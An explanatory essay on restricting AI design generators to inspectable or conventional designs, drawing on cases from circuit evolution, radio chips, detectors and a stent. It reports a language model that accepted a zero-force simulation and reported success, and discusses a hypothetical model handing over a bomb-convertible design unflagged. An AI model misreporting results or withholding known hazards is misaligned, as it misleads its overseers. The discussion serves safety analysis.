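# Restricting AI Design Generators to Inspectable and Conventional Designs

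## AI design generators and the reviewers who must check them

A design generator is an AI system or search algorithm that takes a list of requirements and returns a design, such as a circuit layout, a machine part, a molecule or a program. Engineers already use generators to design spacecraft brackets, radio chips and candidate drugs. Some of these designs work in ways that the reviewers who must approve them cannot understand, which makes it hard to tell what else the designs might do.

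One proposed safeguard is to narrow the design space, the set of all designs a generator can produce. A design-space restriction is a rule, a penalty or a choice of building blocks that keeps the generator to part of that set, such as only modular designs or only designs that follow an established standard. The case for a restriction depends on how much performance is lost, whether reviewers find more hazards in the designs that remain, and whether anyone would keep to the restriction while a competitor ignored it. Chip makers, the writers of engineering codes and the rule-makers of motor racing have restricted designs for decades, so there is some experience to learn from.

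### How a generator arrives at a design

*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (Ryan McClelland, 2022) describes a bracket from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for a balloon-borne telescope called EXCITE. The bracket had to hold a 1.35 kg assembly that redirects the telescope's light, line up with fixed bolt holes, stay out of the light's path, survive the jolt of a parachute opening and not vibrate at frequencies below 100 Hz. An engineer spent about half an hour entering these requirements into commercial software, along with the goal of making the bracket as stiff as possible at a mass of 0.2 kg. The software then ran for about an hour. Such software simulates the stresses in a part, removes material that carries little load, and simulates again. McClelland told Create Digital, for *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, that the method uses gradient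 descent (repeated small steps in whichever direction improves the score) and is not generative in the way a language model is.

Physicists have run the same kind of loop on a far larger problem. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, in the United States, bounce lasers along arms kilometres long to measure tiny distortions of space. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) began with a template, a grid of mirrors and beamsplitters that turns into different detectors as its settings change. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. A simulator scored each candidate on its sensitivity at 100 frequencies and subtracted points for impractical amounts of laser power. With fewer frequencies, the search often returned pathological designs, presumably ones that did well at the tested frequencies and badly in between. The program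 kept a pool of thousands of candidates, picked from it with a preference for the good ones, adjusted their settings, and replaced a candidate whenever it found a better version. After roughly 1.5 million processor-hours, it had 50 designs that beat a planned successor to LIGO. The team had also tuned the successor's design by computer to make the comparison fair.

A design generator takes requirements, scores candidate designs and returns the best one. A property that appears in neither the requirements nor the score can turn up only by luck or as a by-product. Neither of these scores had a term for whether a person could follow the design. The physicists ran a separate routine to delete elements that had no effect on sensitivity, but this doesn't explain the elements that remain. Rana Adhikari said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025)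 that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". Even after a clean-up, the team needed months to work out what one design was doing. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the detector, probably to exploit a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had tried.

Some generated designs are easier to understand. In an account that NASA published, McClelland said the brackets look "somewhat alien and weird" but make sense once people see them in function. When a generator's score ignores comprehension, whether people can understand a design is left to chance, though the odds are fairly good for a single piece of metal. Generators can also produce designs faster than people can review them. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland estimated that human designers complete one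 iteration every week or two, while the software completes about one a minute. A review office that needs months per design could check only a small fraction of that output.

### Search and design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) offers a general account of why this happens. Flint calls the loop above "search" and uses "design" for what human engineers mostly do, which is to understand their materials and build things up piece by piece. In Flint's account, design alternates between construction and factorization, while search is construction alone. In construction, the engineer puts pieces together until something works. In factorization, the engineer rearranges the result into parts that each have a short, true description, so that everyone can stop thinking about their insides.

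Flint argues that selecting designs only for performance will tend to produce tangled ones, because tidy designs are rare. Nearly all valid Python programs are tangled, and a search through them one by one would take a very long time to reach one that could pass a code review. This is a decent argument about the default, but it counts all possible programs, while a generator returns only those that score well, and these could be tidier than average. Flint partly concedes this for living things, whose partial division into subsystems may come from the limited room in a genome. Other pressures can produce some order too.

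The essay's main example is sorting. Suppose lives depend on a piece of software that puts lists of integers in order, and the programmer knows none of the textbook methods. The programmer could train a neural network on unlimited free examples. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would refuse to deploy it, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the tests don't cover the network's behavior beyond them. To be confident, Flint would have to go through the network layer by layer, writing readable code for each piece until the pieces formed an algorithm. The alternative is to write the algorithm in Python from the start, so that the product itself is readable. A formal proof would also be enough, even for code that nobody could read, but it needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. Sorting has such a statement, but most engineering problems have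 none, or have one that covers only part of what people want.

Flint uses this to define a comprehensible artifact. A "helpful story" about an artifact is an account that is simple and accurate. Simple means easy for a human to understand, which Flint distinguishes from short. Accurate means that someone who treats the story as the whole truth about the artifact will not be harmed or surprised. An artifact together with a helpful story is an "abstraction layer". A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by a limited amount of glue. The limit on glue lets a reviewer check each story against the parts beneath it, level by level, without ever having to hold more than a fixed amount in mind.

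People can divide a car into parts that each have a simple description, but after centuries of botany they still can't do this for a tree. Nor can they do it for a neural network that tells cats from dogs, although the network as a whole has a simple description (it takes a picture and returns a label) that lets people use it as a component. Flint, who hoped that researchers would learn to automate design as well as search, points out that regulators already rely on this kind of understanding. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft based on test results and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

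Practical review needs a looser definition than the recursive one. A design is inspectable if a qualified reviewer can, with reasonable effort, trace how its parts produce its behaviour. Much depends on what counts as reasonable. A team of leading specialists did work out how the detector with the extra ring operates, but it took them months, and few approval processes could devote that much expert time to one submission.

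### A danger that nobody asked about

A reviewer would look for designs that don't work and for designs that work but are dangerous. Testing catches many of the first kind. The second kind is harder to catch, as John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) illustrates. A user asks a future language model, "GPT-N", for a cheap and simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The model supplies a design that works exactly as promised, the user shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said so if asked, but the user never thought to ask. By the time somebody works it out, the plans have spread too widely to be withdrawn.

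The scenario doesn't depend on the design being hard to understand. Even if the plans labelled every coil and explained every subsystem, the generator would convert into a bomb just as easily, and a reviewer who checked only that it delivered power without hurting its owner would pass it. Inspectability therefore helps only a reviewer who looks for the danger, but it helps that reviewer a lot. They can work out on paper what would happen if a builder removed the part that limits the reaction, whereas with an untraceable design they would have to run a dangerous experiment to find out.

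In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), Wentworth again argued that an overseer could read all of an AI system's reasoning and find no trace of a harmful side effect, because the system never considered it. The overseer would have to predict the harm unaided. In the comments, Ramana Kumar explained that generators are likely to be better at function than at safety because it is easy to build a feedback signal for whether a machine works, but hard to build one for whether people will be happy with the outcome. William_S suggested rewarding a system for writing critiques that leave people unhappy with a proposed action, and thought this would be hard but perhaps tractable.

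One reader of the original scenario also objected that it is really about dangerous technology in too many hands, and that the remedy is to control who gets access to the model. Another pointed out that plans are not a weapon until somebody obtains the materials. Both objections have some force against the garage fusion scenario, but much less against a product that does harm in ordinary use without anyone intending it, such as leaded petrol. An American Affairs review that defends the fuel's usefulness reports that the writer Vaclav Smil puts it among the inventions that "turned from welcome to undesirable". The additive was a known compound of lead, and a clearer diagram of the molecule would not have prevented the pollution.

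Wentworth added in replies to readers that a safeguard designers build into a system risks error only once, whereas one that relies on users to be careful risks error at every use. This is much of the appeal of restricting a generator rather than trusting people to question its output. But the restriction protects only against dangers that happen to lie outside the permitted designs, so what it selects for matters a great deal.

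### Inspectable designs and conventional designs

A design can be traceable by a reviewer without being conventional, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two aims. A conventional design uses parts, layouts and principles with a record of use in its field.

A garden gate held shut with a bent spoon and a rubber band is inspectable, because anyone can see how it works in a few seconds. It isn't conventional, because such a latch has no record of use, and nobody knows what the rubber will be like after a winter. Flint compares badly kept software to an old house where generations of owners have added new electrical cables without removing the old ones. The cables, switches and sockets are all conventional, with long records of use, but an electrician who tries to trace the cables loses count and has to start again, so in practice the wiring can't be inspected.

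Inspectability helps reviewers answer the questions they think to ask, while a conventional design's record of use helps with some that nobody thought of, because years of service have already exposed many unexpected problems. Convention therefore seems the better defence against Wentworth's kind of hazard. But a record covers only the conditions that people have met so far, and a new arrangement of familiar parts has no record as a whole.

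In practice, inspectable designs do tend to be conventional, because reviewers understand new things by comparing them with old ones. Quanta Magazine reports that Mario Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a generator to find an experiment that entangles (links the quantum states of) particles with no shared past. The design was simpler than the standard arrangement from 1993, but it was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and a team in China built it in December 2024. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes a newer system from Krenn, Arlt and an international team that proposes unusual experiments in a form researchers can readily understand. If generators can do this in other fields, a rule requiring inspectable designs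 would not also have to require conventional ones.

### What a restriction costs

Either kind of restriction may rule out the best design. The restriction cost is the performance lost by using the best design the restriction allows instead of the best design overall, as a percentage of the best overall design's performance. If the lightest bracket that can do a job weighs 100 g, and the lightest one that also meets the restriction weighs 108 g, the restriction cost is 8 g out of 100 g, or 8%.

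McClelland's bracket gives a real figure for the performance lost to a design restriction, although that restriction concerned manufacturing rather than review. The software produced one version for 3D printing and another for milling, an older and better-proven process. On a measure of stiffness for weight, the printed design reached 885 hertz per kilogram and the milled one 740, about 16% less. Simulations predicted that the printed design would also be stronger, but in load tests the milled part was significantly stronger. The performance lost to a restriction therefore depends on the measure chosen, and a loss predicted by simulation may not appear in physical tests.

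The performance lost to a restriction is the difference between the best design that meets it and the best design found without it. The best hand-designed bracket from expert engineers that a workshop could plausibly make reached 240 hertz per kilogram, and the restricted generator reached three times that. This is a good reason to use a generator, but it doesn't measure the performance lost to the restriction. Nobody knows the best possible design with or without the restriction, only the best one that a search has found so far, so a better search of either set would change the estimated percentage lost. Ten optical elements alone allow more than 100 million detector layouts, by Krenn and colleagues' count.

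How much a given percentage matters depends on the field. An extra 8% on a shelf bracket is negligible. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive if the generator's ideas had been available during its construction, which is an enormous amount to give up in an instrument that measures distances smaller than a proton.

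## What designs gain and lose outside conventional practice

Restricting generators to conventional designs would rule out some circuits that work remarkably well and some that fail when the room gets warmer. Both traits were present in a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

### A circuit without a clock

Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz audio tone from a 10 kHz one by keeping its output high for one and low for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with many small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. An evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps the ones that score well, searched for a circuit that fit within a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto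 the real chip, played it half-second bursts of both tones, and scored how closely the output matched the ideal.

Engineers who use these chips follow rules that make the cells behave as clean on-off switches. The most important rule restricts loops, where a cell's output leads back to its own input. A clock, a regular pulse shared across the chip, usually lets loops update only at set instants, so that every cell has time to settle. Thompson provided no clock and dropped the rule about loops. He also did not require the circuit to consist of modules with separate jobs. The cells are actually amplifiers that react within nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and the search could use any of their behavior.

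The resulting circuit was close to perfect on the test and considerably smaller than a conventional circuit made from the same resources would have been. But *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) reports that it worked only within about 5°C of its normal temperature. Warming or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies that the circuit separated. The same configuration also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. The search had scored every candidate on one chip in one laboratory, so it did not favor circuits that would also work elsewhere.

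Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, later studied how the circuit worked. They forced cells to a constant output to see which ones mattered, and found that a few cells with no connection to the rest of the circuit still affected its reliability. These cells sat next to the paths of important signals and seemed to change those signals' delays slightly.

The circuit's timing was stranger. In each cycle, the low tone holds the input high for 500 microseconds and the high tone for 50. All activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behavior. The researchers' best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged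 during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

This design is not inspectable by any reasonable standard, but a reviewer can sometimes rule out a particular danger without being able to explain the design. A circuit with loops and no clock might run properly for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, which a short test would miss. Thompson and Layzell found that this kind of delayed failure is very unlikely here, because every cycle of the tone resets the whole array to the same fixed state.

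### What the early experiments established

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, put forward three hypotheses:

1. Conventional methods keep to limited regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it.
2. Evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the regions outside, so they might find better designs there.
3. In practice, evolutionary algorithms can produce designs that lie beyond conventional methods and are in some sense better.

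They concluded that the first two were true. They called the third a good working hypothesis, because useful, radically unconventional circuits were "in sight" but had not yet been achieved.

The same paper describes an experiment that nearly isolates the effect of the rules. The team evolved a hardware controller for a robot, using a conventional architecture both with and without the orthodox design constraints. Without the constraints, the search used extra capabilities in the hardware. This is decent evidence that design rules can exclude useful capabilities, though it comes from one small robot.

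Thompson compared the tone discriminator with what conventional methods would produce, not with what the same algorithm would have found with a clock and the usual design rules. Some of the saving in cells could therefore come from a thorough search rather than from dropping those constraints. Most of it probably doesn't, because the circuit measures time using behaviour that the rules are meant to suppress.

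Layzell also built a test board for evolving circuits, partly because engineers can't reach the inside of an FPGA with instruments. Jon Bird and Layzell used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regular wave by themselves. In 2002 they reported that some of the successful circuits were amplifying a radio signal from a nearby computer instead of generating a wave. The board's wiring acted as an aerial. The circuits were scored on whether they produced a suitable wave, regardless of its source.

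A restriction to known oscillator circuits would probably have prevented this. Testing the circuits in a shielded box would also have prevented it, while leaving the search free to find new kinds of oscillator. But an engineer only thinks of the box after suspecting that radio interference might matter, whereas the restriction works even if nobody suspects it. This advantage has to be weighed against the performance lost.

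### Radio chips drawn pixel by pixel

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has since produced much stronger evidence for the third hypothesis. The group designs chips that send and receive radio signals. At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal on such a chip affects the signal as much as the transistors do. Human designers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. The group's *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect the best familiar shape to be near the best possible one.

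In inverse design, the engineer specifies the desired behaviour first and then searches for a shape that produces it. Here the behaviour is specified as scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at each terminal comes out at each of the others, at every frequency of interest. Accurate simulation is too slow for a search that has to try a great many metal patterns, so the Princeton group trained a neural network to predict the scattering parameters of any flat pattern. A search can then use the network's quick predictions to evaluate patterns, and the engineers manufacture and measure the best one.

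Other groups now use versions of this method. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes one that divides the metal into a grid of pixels and pairs the neural network with a genetic algorithm. It reports excellent measurements from two prototype amplifiers.

The 2023 Princeton paper describes an amplifier that works from 30 to 94 GHz, a more than threefold range. Its maximum output across that range was 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts). Its power-added efficiency, the share of supplied power converted into added signal, was between 16% and 24.7%. In a 2026 article for IEEE Spectrum, Sengupta wrote that one amplifier's layout "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which quotes the article, reports that the group's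 prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

In December 2024 the group published a more general method that handles structures with many terminals. Sengupta said of these designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (The Engineer, *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*). According to SciTechDaily, the next step is to link several structures and eventually to design entire wireless chips.

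The Princeton chips' win over the best human designs doesn't show how much their strange shapes contributed, because the chips may also differ from their rivals in how many candidates their designers tried before choosing one. To separate the two effects, engineers could give the same search program and the same computing time to a conventional template, build the winner in the same factory, and compare it with the QR-code version. If the conventional design kept most of the advantage, a restriction to such designs would sacrifice little performance. The shapes themselves may matter because one pattern has to serve a wide band of frequencies, and a coil with a few adjustable dimensions may not have enough freedom to do that. This explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't show whether it is correct.

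*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and Hossein Hashemi, a professor there, design chip components without a neural network. Their program starts from a simple, readable structure such as a spiral and divides the space into a three-dimensional grid of pixels, on up to seven layers of metal. It adds or removes metal at random, runs a full simulation after each change, and undoes any change that doesn't improve performance. Chenna calculates that one component can have 10^324 possible layouts, and that generating enough examples to train a neural network would take decades.

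The power amplifiers in Chenna's paper, which won a best-paper award at a 2025 radio-chip conference, exceeded 30% efficiency on chips smaller than a grain of rice. Princeton's amplifiers cover a much wider band, where high efficiency is harder to reach, so the figure doesn't make Chenna's better. Two more papers in 2026 applied the method to filters and to an amplifier for weak incoming signals. Each stage of that amplifier looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages work well together. Chenna and Hashemi both say they can't explain why the layouts work.

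The cause of the gain is uncertain here too. Gruet attributes much of the improvement in performance and size over earlier algorithmic designs to the use of several metal layers, where the Princeton work used one. A restriction could allow all seven layers and still require recognisable coils. Each run begins with a conventional spiral, so the program could record how much it gained by departing from it. A fair test would adjust the spiral's dimensions first, because an untuned spiral would be too weak a baseline.

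Chenna's program is already restricted to layouts that existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips by its standard process. Sometimes the conventional design breaks the factory's rules. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026), the gaps in a standard type of filter violated fabrication rules, so the researchers used their generator to produce an alternative they could make.

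Savings in size can be worth a lot by themselves, and a company would want a very good reason to give up large ones. Chenna puts the price of chip area at $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports that an algorithm has shrunk three components by up to 500 times in chips that carry light instead of electric current.

### Detectors and a fairer comparison

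Krenn and colleagues used a better baseline for their gravitational-wave detectors: Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO. They tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings separately for each range of frequencies, so any remaining advantage of the new detectors should come from their layout.

The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity that the team found in each range. All the figures come from simulation.

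| Target | Frequencies | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

At 10 to 30 Hz, tuning the familiar layout seems to have achieved more than replacing it. The drop from 9.5 to 2.2 implies that tuning alone gave a factor of about 4.3, though this is a rough estimate because the two peaks may fall at different frequencies. For supernovae, nearly all of the peak gain came from the new layout. A comparison with only the original Voyager would therefore greatly overestimate the loss from a restriction at 10 to 30 Hz but be about right for supernovae.

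Average gains better show how much sensitivity the restriction would lose. The best supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive on average as the tuned Voyager, so keeping the familiar layout would lose about 38% of that sensitivity. For neutron-star mergers, the average gain was 4.1 times, and the loss would be about 76%. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect mergers 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it covers almost 69 times the volume of space and is expected to detect almost 69 times as many.

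These percentages are far above the 10 to 15% that Rana Adhikari estimated for LIGO itself, probably partly because the averages cover narrow ranges that the generator targeted. The main comparison also left out some kinds of noise that a real instrument would have. The tuning may not have found Voyager's best settings, in which case some of the improvement credited to the new layouts came from the search.

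The search program matters a great deal in this field. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to stand in for the slow simulator while they searched a template of the same kind. With 169 settings to adjust, their method took under three and a half hours to reach a sensitivity that took the direct search more than 32 hours.

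### What the physicists managed to understand

Krenn and colleagues simplified three of the best designs by hand. They made each mirror almost fully transparent or almost fully reflective and kept the change if the sensitivity barely moved. Then they removed unneeded spaces, merged some parts, and tuned what was left.

Most of the designs the team examined shared an unusual arrangement. In LIGO, one laser feeds a beamsplitter that divides the light between two arms. In the generated designs, two lasers feed the arms directly, and a beamsplitter at the corner of the L combines the light. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers in place of Voyager's single 152-watt one, and the arrangement has one fewer quantity to control. But the two lasers must stay synchronized more precisely than current technology may allow. The team suggested splitting the beam of a single laser instead.

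The supernova design uses the pressure of light. It contains a short cavity between mirrors of only 10 grams, which brighter light pushes further. This movement changes the distance the light travels, and the arrangement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise. Physicists already knew a simpler form of the effect, called an optical spring, and could recognise the design as a generalisation of it. The design departed from detector practice but relied on familiar physics, so experts could work out how it operated once they had removed its unnecessary parts.

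Simplifying the neutron-star design halved its sensitivity, a loss the team accepted deliberately. The halving is one of the few direct figures for how much performance a generated design can lose when it is made easier to understand. It may overstate the loss, since a generator that looked for simple designs from the start might do better than physicists trimming a complicated one. Adhikari's group says on its Caltech Experimental Gravity page, *Generative Optical Design*, that the hand-simplified designs retain most of the improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the halved sensitivity here. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, expect that physicists will need new interpretation tools to use such designs.

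### How the detector designs went wrong

When Krenn and colleagues tested too few frequencies, they got detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, which would be nearly useless for observing the sky. Testing more frequencies solved the problem without further restricting the layouts.

A more serious failure was that the team's simplified designs with short cavities had unacceptably high thermal noise, the faint jitter of warm mirror coatings. In a short cavity the beam covers only a small spot on each mirror, so less of the jitter averages out. The search had allowed light paths as short as 10 centimetres, and the score used to produce these designs did not include thermal noise. The team raised the minimum to 5 metres and tuned the designs again. This narrow restriction on the design space addressed a specific, known fault and left the unconventional layouts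 in place.

There may be more faults of this kind that haven't been found yet. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists seismic noise, the motion of the mirrors' suspensions and the control of their alignment among the effects that its standard score leaves out, and says including such effects could change which layouts are best. It also found that some beamsplitters must match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1%, while other parts can be off by 10% without harm. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing a single setting could alter a detector's predicted properties by as much as ten orders of magnitude. More than 95% of their million random designs exceeded hardware limits, usually because too much light fell on some component. But their template can also represent a simplified LIGO, so this sensitivity isn't unique to unfamiliar layouts.

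Unconventional designs are not always fragile. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that devices from the college's own inverse-design method maintain their performance despite small manufacturing variations. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum had earlier proposed evolving robust circuits by making robustness one of the search's selection criteria. This can work for variations that engineers know about, such as temperature or the thickness of a metal layer. It would not have helped with the radio signal from the computer unless somebody had thought to test the circuit with the computer switched off.

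People can tolerate a more fragile design when operators look after the product. Caltech Experimental Gravity points out that retuning other parts can compensate for many errors in a detector, much as LIGO's operators adjust theirs after installation. A phone has no operators, so a radio chip that drifted with temperature as Thompson's circuit did would be defective, however small and efficient it was.

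## How a generator can be restricted

Engineers can restrict a generator through the language in which it writes designs, the limits that candidates must meet during the search, the score, or a filter or rewriting step applied to the finished designs. The search for gravitational-wave detectors by Krenn and colleagues used all four. It represented detectors as a grid of mirrors and beamsplitters (the language), required light paths of at least 5 metres (a hard limit), subtracted points for impractical laser power (a penalty), and deleted useless elements at the end (a rewriting step). Most of these restrictions kept the detectors buildable, and only the deletions made them easier to follow. Engineers could use the same tools to help reviewers, but each tool can fail in a different way.

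### The language of designs

A generator can only return designs that its output language can express. The most restrictive languages are lists of named dimensions with a permitted range for each. A parts library is looser, because the generator also chooses which parts to use and how to connect them. Source code is looser still, because a general programming language can express almost any procedure.

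Restricting the language a generator writes in is attractive because nobody has to catch violations. But a permissive language guarantees little. If most valid Python programs are tangled, as *Search versus design* argues, requiring generators to write Python gives reviewers readable lines but not necessarily a readable program. A restrictive language rules out good designs along with bad ones, and the people who wrote it may never find out which good designs it excluded.

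The loss can be large even for a very simple part. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) tried to shape a hole in a metal plate to minimise the peak stress at its edge when the plate was pulled. With a language of two values, the hole's width and height, a standard optimisation program reduced the peak stress to 27% below that of a circular hole. With a language of up to 26 values, which allowed eight smooth bumps on the edge, the best run by a language model reduced it to 47% below. The best ellipse found had 37% more peak stress than the best hole with bumps. The two searches used different methods, but the 14 trials in the ellipse search were probably enough to get close to the best ellipse, so most of the gap seems to come from the difference in language.

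### A stent in 1,650 named values

The main design problem in the same study was a stent, a small metal tube of zigzag rings that holds a blood vessel open. A balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, and the metal strains most at the bends of the zigzag, called crowns. This stent was made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but is less ductile than the alloys in permanent stents, so high strain in the crowns can damage the stent.

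GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had 15 simulations of about two hours each to lower the strain, including one of the original design. It wrote its designs as short files of named features. For example, a file could give the crown at 150 degrees on ring 2 its own width, move it along the tube, and add up to six bumps to its edges. The simulation results used the same names, so Astra could match a peak in the strain to a feature it could change. A file could set about 1,650 values across 60 crowns and eight links, but it could not change the number of rings, crowns or links. The new stent also had to open as wide as the original, shorten no more as it expanded, and use no more metal, with small tolerances on the width and shortening.

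The score was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, which six of the 60 crowns exceed. Astra lowered it by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for $19 of model use. Three quarters of the reduction came from its first round of three designs, when it tried new edge shapes on every crown. Later rounds mostly refined those shapes and made the straight legs between the crowns about a fifth longer.

Astra usually sorted the crowns into two or three groups and used one shape for each group, so a person could write such a design down in 27 to 40 values instead of 1,650 independent numbers, which a reviewer could hardly make sense of. The score didn't reward this regularity. Flint's expectation that search produces tangled designs may therefore apply less to language models, which have learned from the work of human engineers, though one stent is weak evidence. The best design also had individual corrections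 to 20 crowns, mostly bumps of 0.01 to 0.02 mm. These corrections improved the score by less than it varied when the same design was rebuilt, so a reviewer could probably have insisted on the regular version without measurably worsening the score.

Astra also gave reasons and predictions with each design. Its score predictions were off by 0.010 to 0.020 in the first round and by at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. In its closing summary, Astra attributed the largest gain to "spreading crown bending, not simply thinning struts". To test whether Astra used the results, the researchers replayed part of the run with the strains swapped between crowns. Astra then mostly predicted the highest strains where the swapped data placed them, so it was reading the data. But its main reinforcement didn't follow the swapped data, and the test couldn't show why. A reviewer therefore could not be sure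 that Astra's stated reasons were complete.

Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving points on the surface of its simulation mesh, with the same budget. Tosca moved about 17,600 points on the stent, none of them tied to a named feature. It lowered the score by 10% within three simulations and then made no further improvement.

The comparison favors the restricted language but doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. Tosca moves points in small steps and can't change proportions such as the length of the legs. Its target was peak stress rather than the strain score, its set-up did not include the limits on width and shortening, and it had no general knowledge of stents. When it started from a design Astra had proposed in a single reply, it got 20% below the original. The researchers say an expert with a different set-up might well succeed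 with Tosca. They did not run Astra directly on the surface points, which would have shown how much the named values helped or hurt.

In its second run, Tosca did make a change that Astra's language excluded. It thinned every leg, by 0.24 mm on average, and moved the metal onto the crowns. Astra couldn't do this because its language gave each leg the same width as its crown. When asked at the end which changes it would have made if the language had allowed them, Astra listed independent leg widths first.

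The researchers had already extended the language in response to Astra's earlier wish list from pilot sessions, which included smoother reinforcement beside the crowns and inner edges that were not circular. They added the edge bumps, which account for most of the 1,650 values. They extended the language only between runs, and the final run had the complete version from the start. Extending the language on request is a sensible way to build a design tool, but it would weaken a safeguard. If developers widen the language whenever it limits the generator, it will eventually exclude little that the generator would have used. Someone would also have to check that reviewers can still follow designs in the wider language.

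People kept control of the simulation set-up, the score and the limits. A side experiment on a metal bar, in which several language models had to write the whole study themselves, supports this choice. In three of nine sessions, the weaker model Qwen 3.5 accepted a simulation that measured the wrong thing, such as one with a pulling force of zero, and reported success.

Dirk Steglich, a colleague of the researchers, also put one of the pilot designs through a more detailed simulation that included damage to the metal and crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon. The design's strain was 14% lower than the original's, compared with 25% lower in the simpler simulation, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. But it needed about 16% more force to crimp, some crown tips touched, and a larger share of its metal reached the stage at which tiny voids begin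 to merge (8.6%, against 7.0%). The simulation used for scoring left out crimping and damage, so the search could not take these problems into account. Named features would help an engineer fix the problems, but finding them required the extra simulation.

### Source code as the language

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in a much less restricted language. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes using the system to find a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused.

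The team chose the code over a neural network trained by trial and error because the code performed better and engineers could interpret it, debug it, predict what it would do and deploy it easily. These reasons would matter even to a company with no interest in safeguards. But the rule is only a few lines long. AlphaEvolve can write programs of hundreds of lines, and writing them in Python does not by itself make them easy to follow.

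### Limits and penalties

If engineers can measure the complexity of a design, they can restrict it directly. Let f(x) be the quantity that a generator should make as small as possible for a design x, such as its mass, and let C(x) be its complexity, such as the number of connections between its parts. A hard limit c gives the constrained form:

minimise f(x) subject to C(x) ≤ c

A complexity penalty gives the penalised form:

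minimise f(x) + λC(x)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much performance the engineer will give up to remove one unit of complexity. If f is in grams and C counts connections, a λ of 1.5 means that an extra connection is worth adding only if it saves at least 1.5 grams. With λ at zero there is no restriction, and with a very large λ the generator returns the simplest design it can find, however heavy.

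The design with the best penalised score is also the lightest design allowed under a hard limit set at its own complexity, because any lighter design that was no more complex would have had a better penalised score. The reverse doesn't always hold, as three invented brackets show.

| Bracket | Mass (g) | Connections | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intricate | 100 | 10 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
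| Middling | 108 | 6 | 114 | 117 | 120 |
| Plain | 112 | 2 | 114 | 115 | 116 |

Values of λ below 1.5 select the intricate bracket, and values above 1.5 select the plain one. No value selects the middling bracket, although a hard limit of six connections would. An engineer who relied on a penalty might conclude that no reasonable compromise exists.

When each added unit of complexity improves f by less than the one before, setting a hard limit on complexity also sets a matching penalty λ per unit of complexity. This λ equals the rate at which the best achievable f would improve if the engineer relaxed the limit slightly. The engineer can estimate λ by changing the limit slightly and rerunning the search.

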